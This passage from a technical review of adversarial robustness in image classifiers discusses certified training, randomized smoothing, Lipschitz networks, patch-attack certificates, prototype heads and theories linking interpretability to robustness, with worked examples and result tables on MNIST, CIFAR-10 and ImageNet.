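which is zero once the image has a certificate at budget ε. This is a form of certified training. The method doesn't yet suit every architecture. Attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies the input by itself, so no single constant limits how much it can stretch a change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

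### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts from the range each pixel can take under an L∞ attack and computes the resulting range for every neuron. Take a neuron with two inputs, 0.6 and 0.3, and weights 2 and −3. With a budget of 0.1, the inputs can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.2 to 0.4. The neuron's sum is lowest when the first input is low and the second is high, and highest in the opposite case:

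2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 and 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.8.

ReLU turns the range from −0.2 to 0.8 into 0 to 0.8. The next layer repeats the calculation with these ranges as its inputs, and the last layer gives a range for each class score. If the true class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no permitted change to the input can alter the predicted class.

If the true class's score lies between 4 and 7 and a rival's between 2 and 5, the proof fails because 4 is less than 5. Training applies the usual cross-entropy loss to these worst-case scores, 4 for the true class and 5 for the rival, which give the true class a probability of only 27%. Reducing the loss pushes the true class's lower limit up and the rival's upper limit down.

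The calculation takes little compute, but its bounds are loose because it treats the neurons in a layer as independent. If the example network contains two identical neurons and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method works well mainly on networks trained to keep their intervals narrow.

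Tighter bounds might seem the obvious improvement, but Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that training on them consistently gives worse networks. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Interval training has its own cost, since it often reduces clean accuracy. All the leading methods therefore now train on a mixture of the two kinds of loss:

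(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (interval loss).

Melis and colleagues change the attack term. Their network learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean image. A separate verifier checks the finished network, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the training worked. These methods run PGD during training, so unlike pure interval training, they don't count as training without adversarial examples.

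### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifying each copy and returning the most common answer. If the top class gets a share p of the votes and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the answer can't change within an L2 radius of

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

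A one-dimensional case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier answers "A" up to a threshold at a distance t above it. Noise leaves the input below the threshold with probability p = Φ(t/σ), so t = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is exactly the distance at which A loses its majority. The theorem behind smoothing is that A keeps its majority for at least this distance with any other base classifier that has the same p. Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantee is another Lipschitz bound. If Φ⁻¹(p) is treated as a score, its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ for any base classifier. In the example, the score starts at 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it stays above zero for a distance of 1.16.

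The guarantee is weak in L∞. On a 784-pixel image, an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 1.16/28, or about 0.04, roughly a seventh of the usual MNIST limit of 0.3. Guaranteeing 0.3 this way would take an L2 radius of 8.4. With the same share of the votes, that would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.6, which would make a digit with pixel values between 0 and 1 unrecognizable.

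Smoothing also estimates p from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least about 0.99993. This caps the radius at 3.81σ, or about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. This cap would explain why one smoothed network in Voráček and Hein's comparison certifies most MNIST images at a budget of 1.5 and none at 2.0. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify.

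Smoothing fits the definition of training without adversarial training better than the other two routes do, because its base classifier is usually trained on images with the same kind of noise that smoothing adds, and never has to be optimised for a worst case.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST

By 2024, the best certified accuracies on MNIST were about 94% at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 73% at an L2 budget of 1.58. The L2 figure comes from Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier, which is not a neural network.

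Neural networks hold the L∞ record of 94%, although that result probably comes from one of the mixed methods that use attacks in training. Two networks trained without attacks had reached 93% by 2022. One is CROWN-IBP, which combines interval training with a tighter bound. The other consists largely of neurons that compute the L∞ distance between their input and a stored list of numbers, so each neuron has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm. The table compares these two networks with readable and adversarially trained models on all ten digits at a budget of 0.3.

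| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-distance neurons | 98.6% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.2% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's trees | 97.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| L∞ version of GLVQ | 96.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | none | 88% |
| Satkiewicz's ten-digit classifier | 98% | none | 80% |

The white-box classifier's 80% is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so the two networks' guarantees exceed that accuracy by at least 13 points. These guarantees, which are for all ten digits, are also higher than the 92% of the classifier's two-digit version, whose task appears easier. CROWN-IBP also has 87.4% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.4, which is large enough to move a black pixel across the white-box classifier's lower threshold.

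The white-box classifier is still smaller and easier to read, and its training never optimised a worst-case bound. But it is hard to argue that its robustness makes up for the lack of a proof, because networks with proofs are more robust on the same task. A better argument for it is that a person can inspect it, although it scores at least 13 points lower.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been fastest for Lipschitz networks in L2. The table gives results that Hu and colleagues collected for their own network and two earlier networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). The last three columns are certified accuracies at increasing L2 budgets. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

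| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

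GloRob reached 58.4% at 36/255 in 2021, so the best figure has risen by about 23 points in five years. Some of the gain comes from more data. Adding generated images gained the same LipNeXt network six points at the smallest budget. Without them, making the network still larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. But more data may not help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 measurement, in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified accuracy.

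These budgets are very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an L∞ radius of less than 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. A radius of 36/255 guarantees about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level. The 81.7% therefore isn't comparable to the 73.71% accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network under an L∞ attack of 8/255. At that budget, the RobustBench entry with certified training has about 32% certified accuracy. On photographs, proofs still cover far smaller changes than adversarial training appears to withstand.

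The method now scales to larger images. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255. A version trained for a budget of 1 has 22.4% certified accuracy at that budget.

### Mistakes in the certifier

A theorem about a network gives no guarantee if the program applying it has a bug. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a certifier in a language that lets a computer check the program against a mathematical specification, and in the process found errors in the original code for GloRob. In one demonstration that Brau and colleagues describe, the faulty code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that budget.

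Certificates can be wrong because of how programs estimate a layer's largest singular value. The standard method, power iteration, approaches the value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a certified radius. If the true constant is 2 and the program stops at 1.6, every certified radius is 25% too large. Other methods avoid this problem by approaching the value from above. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

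On an easy task, a network with a checked certifier can be almost as accurate as one with an unchecked certifier. The MNIST network that Tobler and colleagues certified has 95.4% certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.3, compared with 95.7% for the best comparable network with an unchecked certifier and 95.6% for Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier. On CIFAR-10, however, Tobler and colleagues' simple fully connected networks were far behind the best Lipschitz networks.

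### Whether the network becomes readable

None of these methods makes a network's parts understandable to a person. LipNeXt consists of easily defined operations: rotations, shifts and absolute values. But the best CIFAR-10 version has 512 million parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the digit classifier, and nobody can say what a given rotation of nearly 3,000 channels represents. Interval training narrows the ranges of neurons without giving them recognisable meanings. With smoothing, anyone explaining the final answer also has to account for votes on thousands of noisy copies.

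The best case that Lipschitz-constrained networks are readable concerns their gradients. Khan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large gradients of the output with respect to the input during training. The resulting networks were more robust to adversarial examples made against other models, and their gradients were easier to interpret as explanations. People also found their mistakes more plausible than those of networks with other defences. This is indirect evidence about networks with guaranteed Lipschitz constants, because a gradient penalty limits the output's sensitivity only near the training images and doesn't prove a bound.

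Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, two-class Lipschitz networks whose score F(x) is the L2 distance to the class boundary, with a minus sign on one side. Wherever F is smooth, its gradient has length 1 and points directly away from or towards the nearest boundary point. Adding −F(x) times the gradient to the image is therefore the smallest change that reaches the boundary. The gradient shows which pixels that change would alter, and by how much, so it explains the decision accurately, though it may still look like noise to a person.

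Smoothing could instead start from a readable classifier. Satkiewicz already trained his digit classifier with Gaussian noise, apparently with a standard deviation of 0.25, and it is small enough to classify 100,000 noisy copies of an image with little compute. At that noise level, the largest L2 radius that smoothing could certify would be about 0.95, below the perturbation size of 1.5 at which he tested the classifier, and the guaranteed L∞ radius would be only about 0.03. Smoothing would still give the classifier its first proven robustness, and a person could read how it classified each noisy copy.

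### Small windows and attacks with patches

An attacker who puts a sticker in a scene can completely change a small part of the image while leaving the rest alone. L2 and L∞ budgets describe this attack poorly, but a bag-of-features network is well suited to proving robustness against it. Brendel and Bethge introduced such a network for photographs in 2019, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models*. It computes class scores separately for many small overlapping windows and adds them up, so a person can see exactly how much each window contributed to the answer.

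The same structure limits how much of the network's output a sticker can affect. Suppose the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the network processes windows of 33 by 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart, for a total of 24 × 24 = 576 windows. A square sticker 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 8 windows in each direction, or 64 in all, so the attacker can't affect the other 512.

To provide a certificate, defences such as Clipped BagNet limit the score each window can contribute, because otherwise one window with an enormous score could outweigh all the others. If the sticker affects at most 64 windows and every score lies between 0 and 1, it can lower the true class's total and raise a rival's by at most 64 each. A lead of more than 128 points therefore guarantees that the sticker can't change the answer, wherever it is. The proof doesn't require adversarial training or knowledge of how the network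 scores a window.

Some classifiers add up separate contributions from small windows of the input, and both their interpretability and their robustness guarantee depend on this. But an ordinary deep network scores each window, so a person can see where the evidence was but not why it counted. The guarantee also doesn't cover L∞ attacks, which can alter every window at once. Small windows also prevent the network from using the arrangement of distant parts.

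### Prototypes on top of a Lipschitz network

Khan and colleagues try to carry the guarantee of a prototype classifier over to a deep network. Their model has an embedding network φ, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a head, which classifies that list. Their theorem is that if the head's answer is safe within a distance ε of φ(x), and φ stretches no distance from x by more than a factor L, the whole model's answer is safe within

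ε / L

of the image x. The proof takes one line. A pixel change of length ε/L or less moves the embedding by at most L × ε/L = ε, and the head's answer can't change within that distance. If the head is safe within 0.1 and L is 0.5, the image is safe within 0.2.

Making L smaller doesn't automatically increase the radius ε/L. For example, multiplying all of φ's outputs by 0.1 divides L by ten, but it also divides the distances to the prototypes, and hence ε, by ten, so the radius stays the same. The aim is to separate the classes in the embedding while stretching individual images as little as possible.

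The training encourages this with a penalty on sampled pairs. For each training image x, it draws a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise to x, and it adds to the loss

max(‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² · ‖x − y‖², 0).

The penalty is zero if the network stretches the distance between x and y by a factor of no more than the target L. Each image needs only one extra pass through the network, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032 and gave the penalty a weight of 10.

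Khan and colleagues tested three heads on each of two embedding networks, one trained with the penalty and one without. The linear head is the usual last layer of a neural network. The support vector machine (SVM) is also a linear classifier, but is fitted to leave a wide margin between classes. The GLVQ head stores one prototype per class as an image that a person can look at, and passes it through φ before the comparison. Each embedding network was trained with the linear head and then frozen before the other two heads were fitted to it. The three heads on each network therefore share the same embedding, so the comparison is much better controlled than most tests of interpretable models.

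The table shows averages over five splits of the data. The last column is the mean L2 length of the changes that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on MNIST.

| Head | Penalty | Clean, MNIST | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 98.2% | 79.0% | 0.91 |
| SVM | no | 98.3% | 78.8% | 0.91 |
| GLVQ | no | 97.8% | 79.2% | 1.57 |
| Linear | yes | 98.4% | 76.3% | 1.79 |
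| SVM | yes | 98.5% | 76.8% | 1.79 |
| GLVQ | yes | 98.1% | 76.5% | 2.93 |

On MNIST, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.20, while all three models without the penalty fell to almost zero. At the same budget, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 81% under FGSM, a weaker attack. The prototype head and the penalty each help on MNIST, and using both helps most.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the head matters more than the penalty. Their Carlini-Wagner results on MNIST don't support this, because adding the penalty to a linear head roughly doubles the length of the change needed to fool the network, while switching from a linear head to GLVQ multiplies it by only 1.7. The CIFAR-10 results fit the conclusion better, because fooling GLVQ took changes of length 0.194 with or without the penalty, clearly larger than those for the linear and SVM heads.

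On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the SVM with the penalty was the most robust model under PGD at the budgets where accuracy remained substantial, but the penalty lowered the linear model's clean accuracy from 73.2% to 65.2%. The theorem treats all heads with the same margin alike, so it doesn't explain why GLVQ benefits more than the SVM on one dataset and less on another, and Khan and colleagues leave this open.

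They call their results empirical, not certified, because 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the target L after training. The average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST, just under the target, and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 times the target. Increasing the penalty weight to 100 reduced the violations to 4% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell to 67% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on Imagenette.

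Even a violation rate of zero would not be a proof, because random neighbours rarely lie in the worst direction. If the 16-number MNIST embedding were linear, it would ignore at least 768 of the 784 independent directions in which an image can change, so most of any random change would disappear. An average stretch of 0.028 would then imply a largest stretch of at least about 0.2, six times the target of 0.032. For a head that is safe within 0.1, this would reduce the radius from 3.1 (0.1/0.032) to 0.5 (0.1/0.2). The real network isn't linear, so its largest stretch may differ, but the example shows that a sampled estimate can be far from the limit the theorem requires.

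The attacks were also fairly weak. PGD used 40 steps on MNIST and a single random start, and Khan and colleagues leave AutoAttack for later work. In preliminary runs, they mistakenly included the penalty in the loss the attacker tried to increase, which made the model look much more robust than it was. They corrected this and warn others about it.

The 52.9% is modest for MNIST, where an ordinary network with rounded input pixels kept 64% at the larger budget of 0.3. The model is also only partly interpretable, because it classifies by distances between 16-number vectors produced by an opaque network. Building φ from orthogonal layers would replace the sampled estimate of L with a proven constant and make ε/L a valid certificate, but the embedding would be no easier to interpret.

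## Do interpretability and robustness have a common cause?

Adversarially trained networks often become more interpretable without being trained for it. Tsipras and colleagues attacked several networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training. The attacks on an ordinary network produced noisy versions of the original pictures, while those on adversarially trained networks produced pictures that looked like real examples of another class. If interpretability and robustness have a common cause, making a model interpretable might also make it robust. Researchers have looked for that cause in the training data, in the smoothness of the model and in the way a network packs features into its layers.

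In most of this work, "readable" means only that a person recognises something in the model's gradients. Helland and VanHoudnos avoid the word "interpretability" in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (2021) because they see no clear link between recognisable gradients and a transparent decision process.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples come from patterns in the data that predict the class well but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst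 permitted change to each image:

average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.4 for one feature and 0.8 for another, and an attacker can lower these averages by 0.1 and 1.5 respectively. The first feature is robust because its average is still 0.3 after the attack. The second is useful but non-robust because its average falls to −0.7, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training relies more on the second feature because it predicts the class better on unaltered images.

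To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still clearly shows a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

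| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learned from the visible dogs would call every dog in the test set a cat, and its accuracy would be close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% means the network learned something true about real cats from changes that people can hardly see.

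One weakness of the random version is that the altered images also contain a little robust information about the new label, from which a network can get a small part of its accuracy. Goh measured this effect in a published response. The effect does not explain the result with fixed targets, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues therefore accept that non-robust features are not the only possible cause of adversarial examples.

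Their theory also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, since both networks may learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They trained five types of network on the relabelled images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

In another experiment, they removed non-robust features from the data. They recorded the activations in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer for each training image, then adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first image's label. Ordinary training on the new images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. When they used an ordinarily trained network's activations instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness. The method depends on adversarial training to create the data,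 but it shows that ordinary training can produce a robust model if the data contain few useful non-robust features.

A feature's robustness depends on the attacker's norm and budget, and its readability depends on the viewer, so one does not imply the other. This casts doubt on the "thus" in Ilyas and colleagues' description of non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The stroke patterns in Satkiewicz's digit classifier are easy to recognise, yet an attacker can fool a model on every image if it uses them without thresholds or kernels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* suggests that people may fail to recognise non-robust features because of limited visual acuity or difficulty with patterns spread across a whole image, although Zhou and Firestone's experiments suggest that people sometimes notice them.

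### A two-feature example

The paper's theoretical example shows how one change to a model can improve both its robustness and its gradients. Two classes of points form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the features vary independently, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance.

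Suppose feature A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and feature B has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier's weights are then 1/1 = 1 for A and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for B. The classifier is 98.7% accurate, but it depends mostly on B, which an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can shift by twice its mean. Under that attack, accuracy falls to about 9%.

Adversarial training learns the same means but acts as if each feature were noisier. It replaces a variance s with

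s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ is a constant that gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances become 1.19 for A and 0.117 for B, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. Clean accuracy falls to 86%, but accuracy under the same attack rises to 79%.

The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. The line between the centres of the two classes has the direction (1, 0.1). The ordinary classifier's gradient is at 83 degrees to this line and the robust classifier's is at 40 degrees, so the robust gradient better shows how typical members of the two classes differ. Reducing the weight of the fragile feature made the classifier more robust and its gradient more meaningful, so the two properties have a common cause here. The classifier itself is no more readable, because a person can read two weights equally well whatever their values.

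### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The robust classifier in this example is less accurate on clean inputs, as in the toy problem that Tsipras and colleagues used to show that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They also proved that, in that problem, ordinary training of a linear support vector machine produces the accurate but fragile classifier, while training on the worst case produces the robust one. The two classifiers are equally readable.

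Fragile features can also come from chance, because in a limited training set some irrelevant pixels will happen to correlate with the label. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier for 5s and 7s gave weight even to background pixels. The adversarially trained version gave no weight to any pixel whose correlation with the label was below a certain level. Some non-robust features may therefore disappear with more data, but those in the relabelling experiment clearly help classify new images.

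Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile. A designer who knows which differences matter could make that classifier robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that models will be both robust and interpretable only if people explicitly build human assumptions into training. Satkiewicz builds such assumptions into the architecture instead.

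### Smoothness and gradient penalties

Helland and VanHoudnos attribute recognisable gradients to the smoothness of the model combined with a well-placed class boundary. Their argument starts from an approximation of the loss L for a small change δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x).

The worst change within a budget ε adds ε‖∇L(x)‖* to the loss, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm that also appears in the robustness proofs for linear models. For small budgets, adversarial training therefore does nearly the same as minimising

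L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖*.

If an image has a loss of 0.2 and a gradient with an L1 norm of 5, an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 adds about 0.1 × 5 to the loss, raising it to about 0.7. Lowering the original loss puts the class boundary in the right place, and lowering the gradient norm makes the model flatter around the training images. Smoothness alone does not produce recognisable gradients, because a model with constant scores is smooth but its gradient is zero everywhere. Helland and VanHoudnos show pictures as evidence that low loss and smoothness together are sufficient, but they do not measure how well people recognise the pictures.

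Ross and Doshi-Velez had already trained networks with an L2 version of this penalty. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, report that the L2 version was effective against FGSM, a targeted gradient-sign attack and an attack that changes the pixels with the largest gradients. Shrinking the gradients can also mask them, so resistance to these attacks is weak evidence of robustness. In the user study, people found the networks' mistakes more plausible, which suggests that the networks relied more on visible features. But the same penalty produced both the readable gradients and the robustness, so the experiment cannot show that one caused the other.

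### Training for readable gradients

Noack and colleagues tried to separate a gradient's readability from its size. They trained networks so that the gradient of the correct class's score was small and pointed in the same direction as a target map for each image. To make the best target maps, they averaged an adversarially trained network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image and removed the weakest values. The controls were maps from an ordinary network and maps with randomly shuffled pixels. They also tested a penalty on the gradients of all class scores, with no target map. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD in the L∞ norm.

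| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.2 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty only | 98.1% | 60.6% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Shuffled maps | 97.3% | 54.4% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 98.0% | 56.0% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Maps from an adversarially trained network | 98.2% | 66.9% | 11.5% | 14.3% |
| The adversarially trained network itself | 99.4% | 73.0% | 5.5% | 25.4% |

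On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.2, training with meaningless shuffled maps accounts for 45 of the 58 points gained, probably because it still shrinks the gradients. Readable maps add about 12 points. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the gain depends on readable maps. Noack and colleagues also shuffled increasing shares of the pixels and found that robustness fell even as the gradients got smaller, so gradient size cannot be the whole explanation.

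The readable maps might help because people can recognise them, or because they pass on what the adversarially trained network learned from attacks. Noack and colleagues favour the first explanation because averaging the gradients makes the maps look clearer and usually improves robustness. But averaging could also pass on that network's knowledge with less noise. A better test would use hand-drawn maps, which involve no adversarially trained network. If these did no better than shuffled maps, readability would not explain the benefit.

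The robustness figures may also be too high. Noack and colleagues averaged accuracy over three random restarts of the attack, whereas a strict test counts an image as robust only if the attack fails on every restart. They do not present the method as a practical defence, because it needs an adversarially trained network.

### Stable explanations

An explanation can be stable under attack without being readable. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) train classifiers to keep their explanations stable. They use class activation maps, which give each region of the image a value. These values add up to the class's score, so an attack that changes the score must also change the map. Suppose the true class scores 6 and a wrong class scores 2. To make the wrong class overtake the true one, an attack must remove a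 lead of 4, so the absolute changes in the two maps must add up to at least 4. If training keeps the total change below 4 for every permitted perturbation, the attack cannot succeed.

Their training loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the worst change in the maps. One version searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, and the other searches for the perturbation that most increases the classification loss. The table gives accuracy under 200-step PGD.

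| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Adversarial | 98% | 89% | 0% | 17% |
| Stable maps, search on the maps | 95% | 79% | 14% | 27% |
| Stable maps, search on the loss | 95% | 84.5% | 38.5% | 29% |

Neither version uses an adversarial loss, but both are closely related to adversarial training, because the first searches for a worst-case change and the second runs an ordinary attack at every training step. Since the maps add up to the scores, keeping the maps stable also keeps the scores stable, whether or not a person can understand the maps.

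The CIFAR-10 comparison is weak. The adversarially trained network kept 17% accuracy, far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported. The ordinary network kept 6% at every budget from 6/255 to 10/255, although a good attack should bring it close to zero. Boopathy and colleagues tested only 200 images. They confirmed that larger budgets and more attack steps lowered accuracy, which makes severe gradient masking less likely.

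The results of Noack and colleagues and of Boopathy and colleagues still need confirmation from independent adaptive attacks. Boopathy and colleagues cite Carlini's 2019 re-test of *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, another defence based on interpretability, as a warning about a false sense of security.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argue that stable explanations and robust classification can vary independently. In their tests, an attacker changes an image so that its saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered most, resembles another image's map. The larger the distance that remains between the two maps after the attack, the more robust they consider the explanation. During adversarial training, they either penalised or rewarded changes in the map under random noise. On MNIST, the remaining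 distance was 62 with the penalty, 299 with neither and 657 with the reward, while robust accuracy stayed between 89% and 91%.

But the training also changed the distance between the maps before the attack, which was 93 with the penalty and 806 with the reward. The attacker left 66% of the original distance with the penalty and 82% with the reward, a much smaller difference than in the raw numbers. Some of the other results also look wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, one type of network has higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, which is impossible in a correct worst-case test because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

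The main experiments also apply the penalty and reward only to adversarially trained networks, whose classifications were already robust, so they don't show whether making explanations stable would help a network without adversarial training. The study is a reasonable warning against using saliency-map stability as a measure of robust classification, but it does not disprove Boopathy and colleagues' theorem, which applies to maps that add up to the scores and to changes large enough to remove the lead.

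### Superposition

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if few of those features are present in any one image. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has only one number, h, for two features, "wheel" and "fur". It can set h = wheel − fur, so that a positive value means a wheel and a negative value means fur. This works well if images rarely contain both. If an image has a wheel of strength 1 and an attacker adds a faint texture that raises fur to 0.6, h falls from 1 to 0.4, which is less than half of the original wheel signal.

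In larger layers, each feature can overlap slightly with many others. If "wheel" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 features, an attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 raises the wheel reading by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. The network can learn to subtract 0.3 from every reading, which suppresses accidental overlaps when only a few features are active, but here it leaves a wheel reading of 0.7 in an image without wheels. The attacker can repeat this at each layer, and the added pattern may look like noise because it combines many unrelated features.

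Elhage and colleagues proposed this link to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and demonstrated it in small models. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. When the features are rarer, the network packs more of them into each unit. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks and attacked each with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension in opposite pairs, like "wheel" and "fur" above.

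Adversarial training made the networks represent fewer features per unit, and ordinary networks had about twice as much average overlap between features. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness doesn't depend only on the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it also depends on how the overlaps are arranged.

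They could not measure superposition directly in a real image network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. In 18-layer ImageNet networks, the autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately when the network was adversarially trained, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

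These results fit the theory, but they don't show that superposition causes fragility in real networks. A network that has learned to ignore non-robust features has fewer features to represent, so an autoencoder might reconstruct its activations more easily even if superposition had nothing to do with its original fragility. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. They also cite Ganz and colleagues (2023) and Srinivas and colleagues (2024) as evidence that robust models have gradients that match human perception. The other theories also predict this link, so it does not favour superposition over them.

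### Predictions for a small model

According to the theory of non-robust features, a small model trained without attacks will be robust only if its design or its data keep it from relying on fragile patterns. One could test this by repeating the relabelling experiment with the version of Satkiewicz's classifier that has only strokes and rules. An attacker can fool this version on every image at an L∞ budget of 0.3, so a researcher could alter every 3 until the model classifies it as a 5 and every 5 until the model classifies it as a 3, swap the labels and train a new network on these images. Accuracy well above 50% on real digits would show that the attack used patterns that predict the class. Accuracy near zero would show that the new network had learned only the visible digits with the wrong labels, which would be strong evidence against the theory for this model.

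The conflict between accuracy and robustness should be small on an easy task where visible strokes are enough to tell the classes apart, and larger where accuracy depends on many weak patterns. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, a classifier with 99.5% clean accuracy can have at most 1.2% robust accuracy. Satkiewicz measured 92% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy for a model that distinguishes 3s from 5s. Even if a better attack lowers that figure considerably, this task is evidently not like the toy problem. For photographs, a model that matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary networks, with robust accuracy nearly as high, would show that the conflict is avoidable on that task too.

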